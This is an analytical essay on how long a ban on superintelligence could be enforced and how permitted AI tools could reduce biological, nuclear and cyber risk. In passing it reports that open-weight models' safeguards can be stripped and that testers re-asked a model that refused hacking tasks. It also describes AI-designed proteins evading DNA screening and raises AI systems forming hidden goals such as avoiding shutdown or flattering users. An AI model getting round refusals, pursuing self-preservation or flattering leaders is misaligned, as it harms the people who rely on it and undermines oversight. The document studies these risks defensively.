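Nuclear weapons are an 80-year-old technology, and few governments have them. The yearly risk of nuclear war depends mostly on relations between those governments, so slowing science would do little to reduce it. New knowledge could still increase the risk. For example, if new tools could locate submarines or mobile missiles, a government might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and be tempted to fire first.

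Engineered pathogens are harder to classify because they can create both kinds of risk. An experiment that makes a virus more dangerous carries a transition risk while it is under way, because the virus could escape. If the researchers publish their method, they create a state risk that lasts as long as people can use the method. Cheaper DNA synthesis and better instructions raise that risk further, even if nobody makes another discovery.

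The risk of AI misuse, such as cyberattacks by people using existing models, depends mostly on who has access. A highly capable system poses little danger of misuse while a few trustworthy people control it. If its developer lets anyone download it, the number of potential attackers grows immediately, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

Tool AI far short of superintelligence could increase both knowledge and access. Aguirre's plan would allow many narrow systems, and one that predicted how mutations change a virus could help both vaccine designers and attackers. A chatbot that discovers nothing can still widen access by helping novices do what experts already can, as Zhang and colleagues found for computer-based biology. AI tools that write software could similarly help people with little training carry out cyberattacks or adapt a published model for harmful purposes.

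GovAI's baseline risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the risk over a 20-year deliberation would be 3%. If wider access doubled the rate every ten years, the risk over the same period would be 6%, and if it doubled the rate every five years, 15%.

Faster tools could therefore make a deliberation more dangerous even if they improved humanity's long-term prospects. In the earlier example, doubling the speed of all technology halved the risk incurred over 20 years' worth of progress. But it raised the risk over the next ten calendar years from 1.1% to 1.2%, because society reached more dangerous levels of technology sooner. People who need ten years to decide about superintelligence would face the higher risk.

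Governments could limit the increase in risk from technological progress by controlling access to the most dangerous tools while letting defensive research continue. These controls would do little to reduce the risk of nuclear war during the deliberation. Reducing that risk would require nuclear-armed governments to change how they deal with one another.

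## The spread of dangerous AI while superintelligence is barred

A ban on superintelligence would stop developers from training more capable models, but the danger from AI misuse could keep growing. People would still have the models that existed when the ban began, some of which anyone can download. Better training methods and cheaper chips would let more groups build models with the same abilities. If those trends continued long enough, someone could build a superintelligence with equipment too small for inspectors to find.

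### Models already in use

Governments would probably leave existing models in service, because so many people and companies depend on them. Users would also learn to get better results from these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods that improve a model's results without further training, by giving it more computing time on a problem.

Some models are already useful to attackers. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A ban on training larger models would not remove this ability from existing ones.

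### Open weights and distillation

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can remove the model's safeguards and run it in private. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered few refusals when it tested such open-weight models on hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and the testers asked again.

Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on hacking, and put the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

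These figures may make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

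If a ban froze the best closed models but let others keep training, open-weight developers could catch up within a year or so. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations would allow this, since it is higher than Epoch AI's estimates for leading models of 2025, including 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, propose a limit a thousand times lower, 10^24, in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). At least at first, that limit would stop developers from building another model like the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train.

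Developers can also copy abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computing. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models, a result that reflects distillation combined with other improvements. A distilled model mostly learns what its teacher can already do, so distillation spreads existing dangers more than it creates new ones.

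### Better methods and cheaper chips

Developers need less computing power each year to train AI to a given level of ability, because they find better algorithms and prepare better training data. A 2024 study estimated that the computing power needed fell by about two-thirds a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only the first and largest stage of training.

Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several ability levels, he measured how quickly the least computing any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. He forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

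A reader objected that the results for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Both are good reasons to distrust the 60-fold figure. But when asked for a forecast, the same reader predicted a reduction of about 13-fold over the next year on Scher's measure. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

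The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability can fall quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 got the same score on Epoch AI's index of general ability with about an eighth of the computing. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the two companies' methods that already existed in February, so it would be wrong to convert it into an annual rate.

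Algorithmic progress might slow once nobody could train large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past gains to a few changes that help mainly at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. For very small training runs, of about 10^16 operations, the gain over a decade may have been only 20-fold. This is encouraging for a ban, but the estimates for large models are extrapolated a long way from small experiments.

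Hardware improves more slowly. Matthew Barnett (2023) notes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI processor, cost about $500,000 in 2025. If prices halve every two and a half years, the same computing power will cost about $125,000 in 2030.

### How long a computing limit keeps its meaning

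Suppose that a dangerous system takes D operations to train today, that the legal limit is C, and that the computing needed halves every h months. Developers could then build the system without exceeding the limit after

t = h · log₂(D/C)

months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 66 times MIRI's limit. Just over six halvings would bring its equal under the limit. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need, but the last two columns show what would happen if it took 10^28 operations today.

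| Yearly fall in computing needed | Halving time | GPT-5's equal under MIRI's limit, counting from August 2025 | 10^28 system under Aguirre's cap | 10^28 system under MIRI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of both 80% ranges) | 12 months | 6 years | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold (2024 study) | 7.6 months | 3.8 years | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold (best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress*) | 3.6 months | 1.8 years | 1 year | 4 years |
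| 20-fold (Scher's forecast) | 2.8 months | 1.4 years | 9 months | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold (Scher's highest estimate) | 2 months | 1 year | 7 months | 2.2 years |

The GPT-5 column is more reliable. Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with something another developer has already built, which is easier than building it first because they can learn from the earlier model's outputs and know that the goal is achievable. Nobody could catch up with a superintelligence that did not exist, so the last two columns probably understate how strong the limits are.

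Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would soon reach equipment that ordinary people own. Under MIRI's draft, anyone may run a cluster of up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, governments would have to lower that limit to a single chip within two and a half years to keep the same protection. If it falls tenfold a year, they would have to do so within 14 months.

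### What the MIRI agreement would restrict

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as computing. Their coalition would start with the United States and China, each with a veto, and then take in as many other countries as possible. The main rules for training and equipment are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | Free |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
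| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Illegal, except for authorised purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of older models with more than 10^23 operations | Illegal |
| Running more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Legal only in declared, monitored facilities |

Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running old models, which would be legal, or training new ones. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so one option is to allow only slow cables. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the coalition could cap the number of chips made each year.

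The ban on research would cover better general training methods, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop the computing power needed for dangerous AI from falling. They think inspectors could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside high-risk organisations, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

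Small hidden clusters would be the hardest violation to catch. Intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but the drafters expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At the speed they assume, 16 chips would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, while 100 would take only about four months. The agreement therefore depends on every government, including any that might want to cheat, to trace the chips within its borders.

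The agreement concentrates on preventing large-scale training and lets people keep running existing models. In August 2025 the drafters judged that those models were not obviously able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. If newer models can do a large share of AI research, inspectors will have to monitor what people ask them to do, which the draft agreement describes as harder and perhaps impossible. The limit of 10^24 operations may be out of date too. If the computing needed falls tenfold a year, 10^24 operations in late 2026 can achieve what took 10^25 when the draft appeared. The head of the coalition's technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both governments agreed.

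### The overhang when a ban ends

Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause can fail. If a ban covers only the training of large models, developers can apply years of improvements in chips and algorithms all at once when the ban ends or collapses. AI could then become much more capable within months, leaving safety researchers little time to study the intermediate systems. Barnett adds that governments might foresee this jump and keep extending the ban because they fear it.

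Most of the overhang would come from algorithms. If chip prices halve every two and a half years, a developer with a fixed budget can buy 16 times as much computing power after a decade. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, a rate that produces a 16-fold increase in less than two years. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the total gain over the decade would be almost a million-fold.

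Restrictions on hardware and research would greatly reduce that figure. If chips stopped improving and algorithms took four times as long to halve the computing needed, the gain over ten years would be only about 16-fold. Governments could then spread out even that gain by raising the limit slowly. This is a good answer to the overhang argument, but only for an agreement as strict as MIRI's, because a ban on large training runs alone would do almost nothing to reduce the overhang.

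Even MIRI's version would leave the world's existing AI chips in place, so a government that abandoned the agreement could start training at once. If everyone had dismantled their chips and chip factories, it might need a decade or more to rebuild first. Scher and colleagues accept this danger because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI and expect monitoring to give other governments enough warning.

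### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that governments will restrain one another even without a treaty. If one country tried to build a superintelligence alone, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. Knowing this, no government would try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

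Such threats could help maintain a ban, since a government that cheated would risk losing its data centres. They would also make the wait more dangerous. Governments would have to spy on one another's computing constantly, and permitted work in a large data centre can look much like forbidden work. If a government mistook one for the other and bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, it could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings before each step of escalation, more openness about what data centres are doing, and building them far from cities.

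Treaty inspections would provide much of that openness and make false alarms less likely. MIRI's draft also allows countries to act against a persistent violator, but only alongside a process for settling disputes. In both plans, sabotage works only against equipment that a rival can find. It would deter a project with 100,000 chips far better than one with a hundred, and it is useless against a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. For terrorists and other small groups, Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on tracking chips, protecting the weights of the best models from theft, and having AI companies block malicious users.

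### Whether enforcement could become tyranny

Barnett believes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He infers from one estimate of how much computing the human brain does that people will eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023 and is exactly the amount that MIRI's draft would allow. He argues that even if governments made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within about a decade.

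Every country would also have a strong reason to cheat. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, and he expects advanced AI to be far more profitable. To stop small groups everywhere from improving algorithms, the authorities would have to police what people now regard as free speech. He mentions Bostrom's scenario in which everyone must wear a collar with cameras and microphones. He warns that the damage could outlast the pause, just as decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany.

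One commenter on Barnett's essay argued that governments would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting totalitarian rule, so advocating a pause raises the risk of tyranny only slightly. Barnett answered that totalitarian states were common and powerful in the last century, and that about 26% of people live in closed autocracies today. This evidence shows that tyranny is possible in individual countries, but not that rival governments would unite under a single tyranny to enforce a ban on AI. The commenter's forecast seems right to me, though it also implies that a very long pause would fail.

 

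Another commenter compared a pause to the ban on nuclear tests, which left laboratory research legal. On this view, governments would have much less to police, because they would permanently restrict only dangerous systems and approve others as researchers learned to make them safe.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse. Without a ban, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. They would limit abuse by defining inspectors' powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and making the process transparent. These safeguards are credible while inspectors deal with data centres and a few thousand specialists, but would be much weaker if a dangerous system could run on a home computer. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring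 consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might not work.

### How long a ban could stay enforceable

How long a pause can last depends first on how many countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up.

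A global ban that limited computing but not research might work for roughly two to eight years, if a superintelligence would take 10^28 operations today and the limit were as low as MIRI's. Restrictions on research could extend this. If they quadrupled the halving time, the limit would last 16 years at the tenfold rate and 34 years at the older threefold rate. A reasonable guess for a strict agreement that began soon is therefore one to three decades, although a single breakthrough could end it much earlier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress, and a different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start.

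That would be long enough for the eight-year wait in Binder's model with a high background hazard, and perhaps for the 30-year wait with a low one, but not for a reflection lasting centuries. Starting later would shorten the period, because there would be more chips to find and more capable models in circulation. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had published the weights of many of them.

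Leaders might abandon the ban before it became technically unenforceable. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could at some point have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. As the computing power needed to build one fell, such a project would become easier to hide, and each government would have less reason to trust that the others were still observing the ban.

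## Using tool AI to reduce biological, nuclear and cyber risk

Even a strict ban on superintelligence would probably stay enforceable for only one to three decades. During that time, people could use the AI tools the ban permits to make the world safer, and a lower background risk would justify deliberating for longer. Compulsory checks on DNA orders could make biological attacks by individuals much harder within about five years. Software may become less secure before it becomes more secure. Nuclear risk will probably fall least, because rival governments would have to agree to use the tools together.

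### Developing protective technologies first

Differential technology development means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, use climate policy as an example, where low-emission technologies limit the damage if they arrive early enough. They suggest delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it. For instance, a vaccine defends people against a virus, better containment makes research on the virus safer, and a harmless substitute can make that research unnecessary. The approach works only if governments can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

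Suppose a new method of attack appears in year a and adds h to the annual hazard rate, until a defence that fully blocks it arrives in year d. The cumulative hazard from the attack is

H = h · (d − a)

If h is 0.5% and the defence comes ten years after the attack, H is 5%. Bringing the defence forward by three years and delaying the attack by three would shorten the gap to four years and reduce H to 2%.

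*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this idea to AI. It recommends speeding up applications that help humanity foresee dangers, cooperate or protect itself, such as forecasting systems, automated negotiators, treaty inspectors and monitoring for new pathogens. Developers could do this by collecting specialised training data, writing good tests of performance and setting aside computing power. Forethought expects these efforts to bring profitable applications forward by only weeks or months, but neglected ones perhaps by years. It also points out that anyone can start building a protective tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require wide agreement.

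The proposal assumes AI progress so rapid that a few months' lead can mean a large difference in ability. A ban on superintelligence would slow that progress, so the same lead would matter less. Passing laws, building factories and persuading people to use the tools would then account for most of the delay, and Forethought's advice to remove obstacles outside AI would become the most important part of its plan.

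Forethought also warns that tools for cooperation could help a small group gain and keep power. Governments could use these tools to bind themselves to decisions before they were wise enough to choose well, which would defeat the purpose of a long deliberation.

### Screening DNA orders

Almost anyone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, compared DNA synthesis with more than 200 other points at which defenders could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. An order reveals who is buying and what they want to make. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), gene-length DNA is difficult to produce, so only about 200 companies sell it. Price is no longer much of a barrier. Making the poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002, but the materials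 now cost less than $1,000.

Many DNA providers screen their orders voluntarily, but coverage is poor. IFP's researchers had a short piece of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office without being asked any questions. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers have screening that outsiders can identify.

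IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, with 90% of them recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants attackers to be unable to tell which companies screen. Suppose 80% of companies screen and they catch 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a company at random then has a 28% chance of getting the DNA. If he can try elsewhere after a refusal, his chance rises to 63% over three attempts, but if the first refusal leads the police to stop him, it stays at 28%. An attacker who knows which companies don't screen will almost always get the DNA.

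IFP argues that partial coverage can work, citing hidden radio transmitters that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is too hopeful, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas a bioterrorist may need only one successful order. In IFP's own model, there is little benefit until 50% to 60% of companies screen orders. Zakaria and colleagues would rather treat adoption as a spectrum and help poorer countries join in steps. That may be the best way to raise coverage, but governments should not expect much protection from the early steps.

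The United States issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, who must check every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify their customers and keep records for eight years. Benchtop machines that print DNA in the buyer's laboratory may only run jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private buyers, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also support compulsory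 screening.

American law alone would not be enough, because the United States has only 25% of the companies that sell gene-length DNA. China has 33% and the European Union 11%, so even perfect compliance in all three would cover only 69%. Reaching 80% would require other countries or companies that comply voluntarily. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects US market rules to draw in some foreign companies without a treaty. IFP found that at least one, a German supplier, adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

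AI's main contribution so far is to make customer checks cheaper. In a study that IFP cites, an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate. Cheaper checks could correct an old weakness in screening. Edward You, who represented the FBI when the US government drafted its 2010 guidance, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the drafters worked much more on what people were ordering than on why.

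### Detecting an outbreak

Some attackers will get past the checks on DNA orders, and natural pandemics don't depend on those orders. Metagenomic sequencing can give early warning of both engineered and natural outbreaks. Laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or nasal fluid, so they can find a virus that nobody was looking for. IFP thinks the United States could transform its detection of new pathogens within two to three years by combining this method with AI.

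SecureBio, a non-profit that monitors sewage with several partners, already uses AI models to settle the clear-cut cases among suspicious sequences, which has cut the human workload by about 80% (SecureBio, 2026). The partners' fastest alert, for measles in March 2026, reached local health officials seven days after sampling. SecureBio sees a way to reduce that to five days, and to three with much more money. If infections double every three days, an outbreak is about two and a half times smaller when the alert comes four days sooner.

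Officials could easily lose the days gained by early detection. In 2025 a contractor found fragments of the Covid-19 virus alongside apparently synthetic material in American sewage, and could not rule out a malicious source. The report was full of jargon and reached health officials just before a holiday weekend, and experts took several days to establish that the material was laboratory contamination. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) uses this case to argue for training and clear rules about who acts on an alert.

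It contrasts two American programmes. BioWatch, a federal detection system, raised so many false alarms that local officials lost trust in it. PulseNet, which traces food poisoning outbreaks, introduced genetic sequencing together with trained staff and shared methods, and prevents an estimated 270,000 illnesses a year. An AI tool could explain an alert in plain language, but officials would still need the authority to close an airport and the confidence to use that authority.

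### Vaccines and treatments

AI can design a vaccine quickly. Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) describes the first human test of a vaccine designed entirely by AI, which came from the University of Cambridge. South China Morning Post's *First AI-designed 'universal vaccine' tested in humans* (2026) reports that the vaccine targets a wide range of coronaviruses.

Design was already fast, however. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Trials and production took most of the time in between. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that these steps could take months or years even with help from friendly superintelligences.

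An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how slow the other steps remain. Scientists identified the Bundibugyo strain in 2007, but it had no licensed vaccine when the 2026 outbreak began. By 13 September, the outbreak had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, according to *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) from CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines. CEPI aims to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. One hundred days into this outbreak, its *100 days into the BDBV response* (2026) was still describing plans for Phase 1 trials, the first tests in people. In late August, CEPI funded a fifth candidate that had not yet finished animal and laboratory testing, according to its *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026).

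Lack of money is a large part of the problem. IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report* (2026), from the secretariat that tracks progress towards the goal, found that research funding had fallen for most pathogens and most kinds of product, and that most candidates had stopped at Phase 1. AI may shorten the paperwork for trials, but they would still need funding. *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (Wairimu, 2026) describes how CEPI and the health organisation PATH have tested AI for drafting trial protocols.

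AI could save more time if researchers used it before an outbreak. CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* describes ready-made vaccine designs for H5N1 bird flu and work on several other virus families. Researchers could put the most promising designs through early trials now, so that only the final tests and mass production remained when a related virus appeared. A tool-only period lasting decades would give them time to do this for many virus families.

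Production would still limit how many people a vaccine could protect. One of CEPI's manufacturing partners could supply up to 50 million doses in a future pandemic, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI's regional vaccine manufacturing strategy*, enough for one dose each for about 0.6% of the world's population. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of Covid-19 vaccines, even though the rollout was the fastest in history.

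Masks, air filters and germicidal lamps work against almost any airborne pathogen and would protect people while they waited. But someone has to make them in advance and install the filters and lamps in millions of buildings.

### Nuclear verification, warning and crisis advice

Governments sometimes reject an arms treaty because they can't be sure the other side will comply. New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year, but inspectors last visited in 2020. AI could compare satellite images every day and point out new silos or missing bombers. Warheads in storage are harder to count, since no government wants foreign inspectors to learn how its weapons work.

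Forethought suggests using AI systems as inspectors that would not leak secrets. Two governments could jointly install a system on a sealed computer, let it examine a secret site, receive only a yes-or-no answer, and then erase everything else. But each government would worry that the other had tampered with the system, and researchers cannot yet reliably show that a neural network has no hidden behaviour. The first uses will probably be modest, such as sorting images that human inspectors then check.

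The same method might help enforce a ban on superintelligence. Companies and governments will not let foreign inspectors read everything they ask existing models to do, but an AI monitor could read the requests and report only apparent violations.

Warning systems are a more immediate danger. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, so a leader may have only a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. In 1979 a training tape made American computers show a mass Soviet attack. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger.

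AI could prevent some false alarms by comparing data from more sensors than a human crew can follow. But leaders may then trust the remaining alarms too much. The annual risk of war by false alarm is roughly

h = f · c

where f is the number of false alarms a year that reach leaders and c is the chance that they respond by launching. Suppose there is one such alarm every ten years and a one in 1,000 chance of a launch, which gives a risk of 0.01% a year. If AI reduced false alarms to one a century but leaders became 20 times as likely to act on them, the risk would double. That extra trust would be a mistake. If real attacks came once in 1,000 years, ten alarms out of eleven would still be false.

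Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train such a system on, so engineers would have to rely on simulations and could miss the kinds of unusual coincidences that caused past false alarms. Faster AI could also lead commanders to leave less time for human judgement, and a rival who feared being too slow might do the same. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A binding agreement that also guaranteed leaders a minimum time to decide would be more useful, though much harder to verify.

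AI could also advise leaders in a crisis by translating messages, tracing rumours to their source and predicting how a rival would interpret a troop movement. Forethought thinks that good assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions. But chatbots tend to agree with their users, which would be dangerous here because a leader who already suspected an attack could receive a fluent argument that he was right.

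### Finding and fixing software flaws

A cyberattack is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity, but it could end a deliberation. Attackers could steal the weights of a powerful model, interfere with missile warnings or shut down a country's electricity during a crisis.

People who defend software have an advantage over people who defend against disease, because once a programmer has fixed a flaw, everyone can copy the fix at almost no cost. AI can find flaws and draft fixes, but the program's maintainers still have to confirm each report, test the change and release it. Users then have to install it. Hospitals and power companies often delay installing updates because an update can stop equipment from working.

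This delay has become more dangerous because downloadable AI can now turn a published repair into an attack, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test, before most users have any protection.

Finding software flaws faster makes matters worse unless repair speeds up as much. Suppose people report 100 serious flaws a month in a group of programs and the maintainers fix 80, so the backlog grows by 20 a month. If AI triples the reports and doubles the repairs, the backlog grows by 140 a month. Attackers with similar tools can find many of the same flaws.

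Defenders have better prospects in the long run. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and its developers can search for them before release, when attackers cannot yet see the code. AI can also help write mathematical proofs that a critical program does what it should. A ban on more capable models would give defenders time to use these methods while attackers' tools improved more slowly. Old equipment that nobody can update would remain vulnerable until its owners replaced it.

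### Tools that help attackers too

Some protective tools are nearly useless to attackers, but others help them almost as much as they help defenders, so access rules have to differ from tool to tool.

| Tool | Use in defence | Use in attack | Suitable access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks for DNA orders | Finding suspicious buyers | Learning how to look legitimate | Keep the exact criteria private |
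| Analysis of sewage | Finding outbreaks | Very little | Share widely |
| Protein and virus design | Vaccines and treatments | Disguised toxins, more dangerous viruses | Limit risky functions to verified researchers |
| Search for software flaws | Repairs | Break-ins | Give maintainers access first |
| Analysis of satellite images | Counting missiles for a treaty | Finding missiles to destroy | Share agreed counts, not live locations |

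Protein design is the best-studied case. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and his colleagues used AI to produce about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin, and ran them through the software that screens DNA orders. The software caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. After repairs, it still missed about 3%. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

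In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz describes testing and repairing the software with four DNA companies. The whole effort took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. That was quick enough because the researchers found the problem before any known attacker did. IFP points out that attackers don't need AI to disguise an order for now, since they can buy from a company that doesn't screen.

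Access rules work best when a developer keeps a model on its own computers, where it can check users' identities, keep records and withdraw access. But they do little to stop a government's weapons programme or a trusted researcher who turns to terrorism, and they are useless once people have downloaded the model. A limit on computing power would not reliably prevent these risks either, because a narrow biological model may need far less of it than the systems the limit is meant to stop.

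Rules can also slow defenders. If a small vaccine laboratory must wait months for permission to use a design tool, the gap between attack and defence grows. The most practical approach is to leave tools for ordinary biology open and restrict the few functions that would help someone make a virus more contagious or avoid detection. For tools that search for software flaws, giving defenders a head start is more realistic than keeping the tools secret permanently. Open models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones within four to seven months, so software maintainers would have about that long to write and distribute fixes.

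### Bengio's Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio helps to lead, is designing Scientist AI, a system that would predict events without having goals of its own (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). Developers train today's chatbots to imitate human writing, then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues think either step can give a system hidden goals, such as pleasing its users or avoiding shutdown.

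Scientist AI would learn from human writing without treating it all as fact. If a minister says a reactor is safe, its training data would record that the minister made the claim, and the system would estimate separately whether the claim is true. Its answer should approximate a Bayesian probability:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here y is a statement, x is the context of the question and D is the training data. Developers would never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer, so it would have no incentive to influence events.

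Ordinary software that people can inspect would control any searches or other actions. Before releasing an answer, it would use the predictor to estimate the factor by which the release would multiply the odds of harm, compared with giving no answer. It would withhold the answer if the natural logarithm of that factor exceeded a limit, α. If α were 3, for example, an answer could multiply the odds by up to about 20. The software would then block an answer that raised the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 10,000, which multiplies the odds by about 100, but allow one that raised it from 1% to 15%, which multiplies them by about 17. The designers would therefore need a much stricter limit wherever the danger was already high.

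Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this and nothing in the training favours those few. The proof applies to real training only if that training meets the assumptions. The design also requires a reliable way to separate claims from facts in an enormous body of text. The paper sets requirements for this but gives no finished method.

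LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the system as a research assistant and as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. It could also be a better crisis adviser than a chatbot, because it would have no incentive to agree with a leader. But an honest prediction of how a mutation would change a virus would also be useful to an attacker. The paper's safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, and anyone with a copy of the predictor could run it without the guardrail.

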